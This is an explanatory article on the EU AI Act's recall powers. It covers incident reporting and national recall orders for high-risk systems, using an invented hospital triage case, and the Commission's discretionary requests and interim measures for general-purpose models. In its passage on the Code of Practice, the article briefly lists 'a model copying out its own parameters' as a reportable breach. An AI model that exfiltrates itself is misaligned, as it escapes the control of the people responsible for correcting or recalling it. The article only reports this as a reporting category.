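# Recalling AI after a serious incident: EU duties for high-risk systems, Commission discretion for general-purpose models, and the dispute over recall powers

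## What recall means for AI, and who may order it in the EU

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives public authorities two routes for taking an AI product off the market after a grave failure. If national authorities find that a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, endangers people and breaks the rules, they must, by a set deadline, order it corrected, withdrawn or recalled. For a general-purpose model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and many other products, the European Commission (the EU's executive) "may request" that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it.

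Whether general-purpose models should also be subject to a binding recall power is disputed. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the terms cover and which of the two routes is open today.

### A system and the model inside it

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the Act's definitions. An AI system is a finished product that people can use, a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose model is closer to a component. It can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, but its maker or another developer has to build it into a product before an employer or a hospital can use it.

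For example, company A trains a large language model and sells access to it. Company B uses that model to build a product that ranks job candidates by their CVs, and sells the product under its own name. Employer C buys the product and uses it to fill vacancies. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model or a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. A is therefore the provider of the model, and B is the provider of the system. C is the deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority and not for private purposes. The job applicants, whom a bad ranking would hurt, are neither providers nor deployers.

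B's product counts as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a sensitive use, along with credit scoring, education and law enforcement. Under draft Commission guidelines summarised in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it would stay high-risk even if a human recruiter made the final choice. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November. A's model cannot be high-risk, because that category covers only systems. It can instead have "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which gives its provider extra duties. So if the hiring tool rejects women, the tool and the model inside it fall under different rules and usually under different authorities, even though nobody may yet know which of the two caused the problem.

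### Recall, withdrawal and serious incident

A recall applies to an AI system that deployers already have. Article 3(16) defines it as any measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. Article 3(17) defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent "an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the market". If B withdraws the hiring tool, no new employer can buy it, but C can keep using its copy to rank candidates. If B recalls the tool, C has to stop using it.

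The first of the three forms of recall, return to the developer, means very little for software such as a web service. Disabling is the form that matters, and where B runs the tool on its own servers, B can disable it by closing C's account. The definition also depends on the aim of the measure, so a recall that reaches only half the users is still a recall. And it covers systems made available to *deployers*, a term that excludes anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Read literally, switching off a chatbot for people who use it at home is not a recall. A regulator seems unlikely to insist on this reading, but the drafters seem to have had professional products in mind.

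A serious incident, in Article 3(49), is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

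If the hiring tool marks down women's CVs, that is a serious incident of the third kind even though nobody dies or falls ill, because sex discrimination in recruitment breaches EU equality law. Disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious, so a power cut that engineers fix the same afternoon would not clearly qualify. Near misses fall outside all four kinds. An incident triggers a duty to report, but a recall order depends on what the authority then finds.

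These definitions all concern AI systems, and none mentions models. Yet the current text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page lets the Commission ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Only the first of those three measures has a definition that fits models. Article 3(10) expressly includes the supply of a general-purpose model in "making available on the market", as Article 3(9) does for "placing on the market". Because the definitions of withdrawal and recall leave models out, the Act doesn't define what recalling a model is. In July 2026, legislators amended Article 3 to rewrite the definition of "safety component" and add two categories of company size, but they left the definitions of recall and withdrawal unchanged.

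Analogy fills only part of the gap. If A hosts its model, recalling it presumably means that A cuts off B and every other customer. That would stop the hiring tool at once, but it would also stop every other product built on the model, including those that had harmed nobody, so it would reach much further than recalling one tool. It is less clear whether A would also have to recall a version that B had trained further on its own data, or copies that other people had downloaded. There is a similar mismatch for incidents. The only definition of a serious incident concerns the malfunctioning of a system, yet the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents with systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records.

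### Who enforces which rules, and from when

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages, with 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. It is best known for postponing the duties for high-risk systems. According to its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law), the postponement was due to the late arrival of technical standards and the slowness of governments in setting up their authorities. The Commission had first proposed making the delay depend on whether the standards were ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, but the legislators preferred fixed dates.

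Three kinds of body share enforcement of the Act. Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check products on the market. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where the Act mentions the AI Office, it means the Commission. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI that the EU's own institutions use. The table leaves out AI used by EU institutions and follows the amended law and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

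| Rules | Who enforces them | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as manipulative AI | National authorities; the AI Office for systems built on the provider's own model or part of a very large platform | Bans since 2 February 2025, with two more since 2 December 2026; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine | The same split | 2 August 2026 |
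| General-purpose models | The AI Office alone | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement, including fines, since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems by use, such as hiring and credit scoring | National authorities; the AI Office for most systems built on the provider's own model | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | National authorities | 2 August 2028 |

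The AI Office can also order some recalls, which blurs the contrast between the two routes. If company A stopped selling its model to B and built its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool instead of the national authorities. Since July 2026 it has had sole competence over systems that come from the same provider as the model, or from a sister company in the same group. The exceptions are regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, so it may order a recall and impose daily penalties on a company that does not carry out the corrective action. The Commission can therefore order the recall of a company's chatbot for breaking the Act, but may only request the recall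 of the underlying model.

By contrast, the national authority can act against B's tool but has no power over A's model, which may contain the fault. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply the information the Office considers relevant. The amendments leave this provision unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

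AI in industrial machinery is now almost entirely outside this scheme. The Omnibus moved it to a part of the Act where very few articles apply, and the recall provisions do not. The EU's machinery regulation governs its safety instead, and the Commission must supplement that regulation with matching requirements that apply by August 2028.

### What already applies to systems

The Commission's power to request measures from model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Some reports dated it a year earlier, when the duties of model providers began, but the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* that the start dates in Article 113 did not support this. The Commission itself announced that enforcement would start in August 2026. The postponement of the high-risk duties did not affect this power.

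For AI systems, the procedure for ordering a recall already applies, but the provider's own duty to recall has been postponed. Article 113 sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 and lists exceptions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives in their amended form. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the obligations of their providers and deployers. Those obligations include the provider's duty under Article 20 to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think does not comply. The articles on incidents and market surveillance are in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions, apart from one article on confidentiality that started earlier. The duty to report serious incidents (Article 73), the investigative powers of national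 authorities (Article 74) and the procedure that can end in a recall order (Article 79) have therefore all applied since 2 August 2026.

This has very little effect on high-risk systems at present. The reporting duty in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* binds "providers of high-risk AI systems", but the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Every hiring tool on sale today falls under this rule. The text suggests that no provider yet has to file an Article 73 report about a system on the market, though this is an inference. The Commission could clarify this in its guidance on Article 73, but it missed the August 2025 deadline and had published only a draft by the summer of 2026.

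Article 79 is more useful at present. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, the procedure covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the authority checks the system against all the requirements of the Act. Until December 2027 those are mainly the bans and the transparency rules. A recital reproduced on Springlex, an online copy of the Act, lists the intended targets: high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that breach the transparency rules and present a risk. Authorities can already act against the last two. For example, a national authority could order the recall of software that reads employees' emotions at work, a practice the Act bans with narrow exceptions, or of an app made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, which has been illegal under the Act since 2 December.

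It could not do the same to the hiring tool. If C discovered tomorrow that the tool had been rejecting women for months, B would have no duty to report it under Article 73, and the national authority could not enforce the Act's requirements on data quality, testing or human oversight against B. Equality law and data protection law would still apply, as product safety law does to cars and medical devices, but the authority could not use the AI Act's recall order. The Commission could already ask A to restrict or recall the model, and this discretionary route is the only one in operation for the harms that the high-risk rules address.

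Some countries may also lack an authority that could act, although governments had until 2 August 2025 to appoint one. An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page lists national contact points for eight of the 27 member states, three of them awaiting final adoption. The entries for France, Germany and Poland, among others, are blank. Some of these countries may have appointed an authority but not yet notified the Commission. However, the Future of Privacy Forum found the same eight names in the summer and reported that several governments had yet to make appointments.

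Not every hiring tool will come under the rules on 2 December 2027. According to the recitals, if one unit of a given type and model was lawfully on the market before that date, the provider may keep selling units without meeting the high-risk requirements as long as the design stays the same. Legal 500 warns companies against rushing out a product to take advantage of this, because a later significant design change brings the system within scope, and software of this kind rarely stays the same for long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

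## How an incident with a high-risk system leads to recall

From December 2027, a death or other serious harm linked to a high-risk system will create duties first for the deployer, then the provider, then a national authority. An invented case shows how these duties connect.

On Monday 4 September 2028 a woman with chest pain comes to an emergency department. Software that ranks patients by urgency gives her a low priority, and she dies in the waiting room. Annex III of the Act lists emergency triage systems as high-risk. Forty hospitals in three member states use this system. Its developer first sold it in the spring of 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. Importantly, the software is not a medical device.

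### What the hospital and the developer must do unprompted

The hospital is the deployer, and Article 26(5) requires it to act before anyone has established a cause. If it has reason to think the software may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Once it has identified a serious incident, it must immediately inform the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the developer does not answer within 24 hours, the hospital takes over the developer's reporting duties.

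So the hospital switches the software off and contacts the developer by Tuesday 5 September. This protects patients faster than any later step, but only at that hospital. The other thirty-nine hospitals keep using the software until someone warns them.

Under Article 20, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a developer (the "provider" in the Act) with reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", and must tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The duty depends on a breach of the Act, which a death does not prove. If the developer sincerely believes that its software met every requirement and that the patient's symptoms were unusual, it need not recall anything yet. It must still investigate the causes with the hospital and inform the authority as soon as it knows that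 the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The words "as appropriate" let the developer choose the remedy, and nobody reviews that choice at this stage. The developer will usually prefer a software update to a recall.

### The incident report

Article 73, which the website activemind.legal reproduces in full, requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

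- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms the shared interests of people in several member states;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for any other serious incident.

After a death, the provider must report even if it only suspects a link to its system, and it may file an incomplete report and finish it later. If the developer cautiously counts from the hospital's discovery, it has until Thursday 14 September at the latest. Suppose it suspects its software at once and files on Friday 8 September.

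It is not obvious that the software "caused" the death, since a nurse could have overruled the ranking. Under the draft guidance, an incident is causal if the harm would not have occurred without it, and indirect causes count. The draft gives the example of a system that wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. Harm that results from users' own unexpected errors does not count. The draft sets a higher bar for reporting discrimination. A serious incident includes any breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, but the Commission would require reports only of breaches that interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". A recruitment system that excludes women would qualify, but one unfair rejection probably would not.

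The developer will want to fix its software, but a fix can destroy evidence. Article 73(6) requires it to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft applies this to software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files. The developer doesn't need the authorities' permission, so it could notify them in the morning and release an update in the afternoon. That seems the right balance when thirty-nine hospitals are still running the faulty version, though it leaves the authorities very little time to secure a copy.

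Two exceptions remove many of the most serious incidents from this procedure. For AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73(10) limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights. Software that guides treatment is often a medical device. If the triage tool were one, the woman's death would be reported under the medical-device rules and would not start the AI Act's deadlines. Article 73(9) sets the same limit for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. The draft guidance applies it to AI that runs electricity, water or traffic networks, because the operators of those networks must report under EU security laws. Under that interpretation, the two-day deadline for infrastructure incidents would hardly ever apply to AI that runs infrastructure. But the article refers to *providers*, and a grid operator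 is usually the deployer.

The Commission could still correct this, because its overdue guidance is not final. It took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. However, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the document as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page written after the Omnibus, and no final version appears to have followed. The bank also ties the reporting duty to the postponed start of the high-risk rules, which supports the view that no provider has to report yet. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency has written its own guide to incident reporting, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

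*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that the draft assumes one system and one failure per incident, whereas harm can arise from several systems reacting to each other. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which pushed prices up without any agreement between sellers. The phrase "directly or indirectly" is probably wide enough to include such cases, but each provider reports only on its own system. If a second program had passed the wrong heart rate to the triage software, each company could honestly conclude that the other should report.

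### The seven-day step, and what "mandatory" means

The authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report, which means by Friday 15 September. If the developer had used all ten of its days, the deadline would have been 21 September. For these measures, Article 73(8) refers to Article 19 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general EU law on checking products (European Union, 2024, consolidated text). Under Article 19, authorities "shall ensure" that products presenting a serious risk are withdrawn or recalled, where no other effective means can eliminate the risk, or that their further supply is prohibited.

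This sentence only partly supports people who call recall "mandatory" for high-risk systems, because the authority first has to decide that the risk is serious. The regulation defines a serious risk as one whose combination of probability and severity requires rapid intervention, which comes close to defining it by the authority's own reaction. A past incident does not by itself establish a serious risk, because risk concerns what may happen next. If a patient died because a nurse typed in the wrong age and the software misjudged the case, the future risk may be small, but if the software misjudges most women with heart attacks, every hour of use is dangerous. Article 19 requires a risk assessment that takes account of the hazard's nature and likelihood, but after seven days there will often be little evidence of likelihood.

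The authority must again use its judgement to decide whether there are "no other effective means" of eliminating the risk. The developer might supply a corrected version, or the hospitals might have a nurse confirm every low-priority ranking until the cause is clear. If either measure eliminates the risk, Article 19 does not require a recall. The developer might also voluntarily switch the software off everywhere. That would count as a recall under the Act's definition, so the authority would have nothing left to order.

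The wording also lists a ban on further supply as an alternative. Read literally, it would let an authority stop new sales while the forty hospitals keep using the system. This reading is hard to defend where the danger comes from copies already in use, because a ban on sales would not affect them.

Once the authority finds that software in use in hospitals poses a serious risk and that there is no other effective remedy, it must ensure that the software is recalled. Article 19 makes no exception for a small company, an expensive recall or a popular product. The duty to respond is unconditional, but the duty to recall depends on those two findings. The authority makes the findings itself, but it must base them on evidence and cannot avoid a recall because it would be inconvenient.

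The regulation also limits how far an authority can go:

- It may not classify a product as a serious risk merely because a safer rival exists or because higher safety is feasible.
- Its measures must be proportionate, and it must state the exact grounds for them.
- It may require warnings or special conditions of use only if the product is dangerous in certain conditions or to certain users. A warning could be enough if the software fails only for patients over 80, but not if it fails at random.

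The company also has a right to be heard, which can conflict with the seven-day limit. Article 18 gives it at least ten working days to respond before the authority takes any measure, unless the case is too urgent to allow this. The hearing and a prompt review then come afterwards. An authority that issues a formal order within seven days must therefore rely on urgency. If it does not consider the case urgent, it can do little more by the deadline than open an investigation, demand information or accept voluntary measures. Some countries may be slower still, since the regulation lets them make an authority's powers depend on a court's approval.

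The authority must tell the company how to challenge an order. Article 18 gives the patient's family no equivalent way to challenge a failure to issue one, although national law may. An authority that issues an unnecessary order can therefore expect the company to sue, while a wrongful failure to issue one may never reach a court.

In the example, the authority finds on 15 September that the risk is serious because the same version runs in all forty hospitals. The developer agrees to have nurses confirm every low-priority ranking, and the authority accepts this as effective for now. The authority notifies the Commission, as it must after any serious incident even if it takes no action itself. The other two countries can therefore learn of the case through the EU's rapid alert system.

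### From an investigation to an order

The authority uses Article 79 to assess whether the software is lawful, which a temporary safeguard does not settle. If it has sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate the system against all the requirements of the Act. A complaint or a newspaper investigation could be enough to start the evaluation, even without an incident report.

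If the authority finds a breach, it must without undue delay require the operator to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority sets the operator's deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days or any shorter limit in the product's own legislation. The evaluation before the order has no deadline and could take months for a complex system.

Suppose the authority works unusually fast and finds that the developer trained and tested its software on too few women with heart disease, in breach of the Act's data requirements. On Monday 18 September it sends the developer its provisional findings. The developer has ten working days to respond, until Monday 2 October. On Wednesday 4 October the authority issues its order. With no public holidays in between, the developer must comply by Wednesday 25 October at the latest, 51 days after the death.

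If the developer retrains the software on better data and shows that it now recognises the symptoms, the hospitals install the corrected version and drop the extra check. If it cannot do this in time, the order becomes a recall order and the hospitals stop using the software. Article 79 does not settle whether the authority or the company chooses between correction, withdrawal and recall, but the authority decides whether a correction is good enough. Three weeks is ample for changing a threshold but probably too short for collecting new patient data and retraining a model, so the time limit will make recall more likely for some faults that require retraining. The company must take the same action for every affected copy on the EU market, including those in the two other countries.

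If the company ignores the order, the authority must take provisional measures. It must prohibit or restrict supply of the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it, and notify the Commission and the other member states. If, for example, it gives notice of a recall on Thursday 26 October 2028, the other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If none of them has objected by 26 January 2029, the recall counts as justified.

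An objection sends the matter to the European Commission, which follows the procedure on its *Article 81* page. It consults the authority and the company and decides within six months of the original notification, in this case by 26 April 2029. For practices that the Act bans outright, the limits are shorter, at 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision. If the Commission finds the recall justified, all member states must take "appropriate restrictive measures". The example given is withdrawal, so another country may only stop new sales instead of recalling the system. If the Commission finds the recall unjustified, the country that ordered it must lift it. Neither article suspends the national recall while the Commission decides, but hospitals in the other two countries could keep using the software for months unless their own authorities intervene.

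### Systems that comply and are still dangerous

The authority might find no breach. The provider may have used representative data, tested the software properly and documented its error rate, and the software may still kill someone, because a system that ranks thousands of patients by probability will misjudge some of them. A provider complies with the Act by managing risks as the rules require, even if some risk remains.

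Article 82 covers this case for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 82* page gives the current text. After consulting the national body that protects fundamental rights, the authority must require the operator to take all appropriate measures so that the system no longer presents the risk. The article does not mention recall, but its wording is broad enough to include it. The operator must act without undue delay, and the authority may prescribe a period, but the article sets no limit of 15 working days. The Commission then evaluates the national measure and decides whether it is justified, with no fixed deadline.

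The authority's decision is harder when the system complies with the Act. Under the general product rules, a product presents a risk only if the possible harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. If the software misses one heart attack in a thousand and tired nurses miss two, it is hard to call the software's error rate unacceptable. The Act sets no acceptable error rate and does not require a comparison with human performance. Article 19 still applies to a compliant system if the risk is serious, so compliance alone does not protect a company from a recall.

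### When the AI Office replaces the national authority

All this assumes that a national authority is in charge. If the company that made the triage software had also trained the general-purpose model inside it, the AI Office would supervise that company instead, under the amended Article 75. That rule has no exception for emergency triage, but it does have one for AI related to regulated products, so the case would stay with the national authority if the software were a medical device.

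The incident report then goes to the AI Office, with the same deadlines for the company and the same seven days for a response. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the AI Office must pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. If the developer is in Ireland and the patient died in Poland, the Irish authority receives it. The Polish authority would rely on the hospital, which must inform it directly and which it still supervises as a deployer. A Polish authority that suspects a breach by the developer can ask the AI Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

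Like a national authority, the AI Office can order a recall, but its procedure is more elaborate. It must send the company preliminary findings, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requiring any measure. Before it recalls a system from a national market, it must notify that country's authority. The company can offer commitments, and if the AI Office makes them binding, it can close the case without finding a breach. It may reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments or the company gave misleading information. Articles 79 to 82 do not provide for national authorities to settle cases this way.

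If there is no settlement and the AI Office finds a breach, it orders the company to comply within "a reasonable period". Whether the ceiling of 15 working days also applies is unclear, because the amended Act gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, while a recital refers to its "powers and responsibilities". A company facing a recall would benefit from the narrower reading, under which the ceiling would not apply. The Court of Justice, which reviews the AI Office's decisions, has not yet ruled on the question. After the period ends, the AI Office can fine the company and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover until it complies.

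## What the Commission can do about a general-purpose model

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models come from different articles of the Act than its powers over systems, and they leave the Commission more discretion. At almost every step, the Commission may go further but does not have to.

The AI Office cannot enforce the rules on models that were already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

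### How the Commission learns of an incident

Article 55(1)(c), quoted in full in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider must report both "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Providers of models without systemic risk have no such duty, even if a model contributed to a death. The article sets no deadline in days, and Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems doesn't cover this duty.

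The Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act, does set reporting deadlines. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) gives signatories of its safety chapter nearly the same limits as Article 73, including ten days for a death. It adds a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying out its own parameters. Parameter theft is not in itself a serious incident under the Act's definition, but it matters for recall because a company cannot call back a stolen copy. All the deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. That may be long after the harm, since the hospital deals with the maker of the triage software and may not know whose model is inside. The Code therefore expects signatories to watch news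 and police reports and to tell product makers and users how to contact them.

The initial report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The company must update the report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures, so when reporting ends depends partly on the company's own view of which measures are enough.

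The Code also contains a kind of recall duty. If a signatory concludes that a model's systemic risks are not acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary" before proceeding. But each signatory writes and applies its own criteria for what is acceptable.

Most large developers have signed the code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta was the most prominent company that had not signed when Lawfare described the scheme in May 2026. A company that has not signed must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but it has no set deadline in days.

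The AI Office has no equivalent of the seven-day rule that binds national authorities, so it can receive a report and take no action.

The scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission has recruited, can press the Commission to examine a model more closely. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or should count as having systemic risk. A simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 experts when the panel is full. The Commission then informs the AI Board, where the member states sit, and "may" use its powers, but it doesn't have to, even if the panel is unanimous.

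### Documents, then access to the model

The Commission can ask any provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any further information needed to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* page lists what a request must contain, including its purpose, a time limit and a warning about fines. The provider must supply the information.

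Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office headed its first requests, in August 2026, "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple request" unanswered without a fine, though it may not answer falsely, and only a request by formal decision compels a reply. The AI Act makes no such distinction, so a model provider that ignored a request because of its heading would be taking a risk.

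The AI Office may test the model itself, after consulting the Board, if documents don't settle whether the company complies or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92* (European Commission) lets the Commission appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), this access can extend to the model's parameters, the servers that run it and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, presumably so that the company can't see the questions and prepare the model for them.

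CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, argued in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the access was disproportionate and that switching off logs would conflict with the cybersecurity duties in the same Act. The logging complaint is fair, since companies use logs to detect intruders. The Commission kept both powers. The final text requires the access to suit the aims of the evaluation, and it allows the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the tests require.

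The law firm Orrick (2024) notes that the Commission can inspect premises and interview staff in competition cases, but can do so in cases about general-purpose models only when it is acting as the market surveillance authority for a system. Evaluations have no deadline.

### Article 93, clause by clause

Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and, for companies outside the EU, appointing a representative;
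- mitigate a risk, where an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission faces stricter conditions when it asks for an extra safety filter than when it asks for a recall, which is the wrong way round. It can ask for a filter only after evaluating the model and finding grounds for serious concern, but it can ask for a recall whenever it thinks one is necessary and appropriate. Read literally, these conditions would let it request the recall of a model that it had never tested, that broke no rule and that posed no systemic risk.

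The legislators probably didn't want that. Recall could be read as a last resort under the other two clauses, so that their conditions apply to recall too, but the text doesn't connect them. A court would more likely reach a similar result through the word "necessary" and the principle of proportionality, which forbids EU institutions to go further than their aim requires. If a filter would remove the danger, a recall is not necessary, and the Commission would usually have to test the model to know whether a filter would work. The literal reading could still matter in an emergency, because it would let the Commission make a request before finishing an evaluation.

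The compliance clause leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. So the Commission cannot use that clause to ask a company to report an incident properly or to secure its model's parameters. It can still fine the company for breaching Article 55, or evaluate the model and ask for mitigation. The omission may be a drafting error, but the legislators left it unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026.

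Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, but the company has no right to one. If the company's model has systemic risk and the company offers during the dialogue to mitigate an EU-level risk, the Commission may make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this to the commitments companies make to settle EU competition cases.

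Accepting commitments from the company is attractive for both sides and could be quick, but the Commission has limited options if the company breaks them. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen proceedings that it had closed, much as the AI Office can reopen a case about a system. However, Article 101 does not list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine. The Commission would have to argue that the breach infringed the Act, or make a new request and fine the company if it did not comply.

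The company can also defend itself before the Commission makes a request. Article 94, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), gives model providers the same procedural rights against the Commission as companies have against a national authority, including ten working days to respond.

### Emergency orders

The Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures. The Commission provided for them in its implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, it may order interim measures by decision, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the company has infringed the Act. PPC Land's *EU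 draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) interpreted the same clause in the March draft as a power to pull a model from the market before any formal finding.

That is much closer to a recall order than anything in Article 93, but it may not survive a court challenge. CCIA Europe argued that the Act and the general product rules allow such orders only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that its parent law lacks. The group also warned that an order against a model could disrupt many products at once and might be unworkable for open-source models.

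The point about legal powers is serious, because the two provisions that authorise the regulation refer to arrangements for evaluations and to "procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and a ban on a product is hard to describe as either. The Commission's best precedent is probably *Camera Care*, a 1980 case in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation of the time did not mention them. The Court reasoned that final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. The analogy is imperfect because interim measures in competition law protected the Commission's final order to a company to end an infringement, whereas the final step against a model under the AI Act is a request.

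Article 94 already gives companies a right to be heard, though in urgent cases the hearing may come after the order. CCIA Europe's complaint that the clause gives them no such right is therefore weaker.

Even if the clause is valid, it does not cover a model that is dangerous but lawful, because it requires an apparent infringement. Its example is keeping a model off the market, and it is unclear whether an order could also apply to copies that customers already hold. Disobeying an interim measure is not on the list of grounds for a fine, so the Commission would again have to present it as an infringement of the Act.

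### Whether a request binds

A provider can't safely refuse a measure requested under Article 93 of the AI Act, even though "request" ordinarily implies a choice. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined. Articles 91 and 92 also use "request" for information and access that the provider must give.

On the other side of the argument, Article 93 does not state, as both of those articles do, that the company "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. It uses "by decision" and "binding" only for commitments. And where the legislators wanted an order, as in Article 79 on systems, they wrote that the authority shall "require" action.

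A Commission request under Article 93 is probably binding, whatever the drafters called it, because the law punishes refusal. Some people describe the article as an invitation, which understates its force.

A recall order for a system differs from a Commission request about a model mainly in what happens if the company refuses. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on halting AI agents, a national authority must step in itself if a company ignores its order, whereas the Commission may fine a company that ignores its request but does not have to. The Commission has no power to switch a model off. Even for the systems that the AI Office supervises, coercive measures on national territory involve national authorities, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes.

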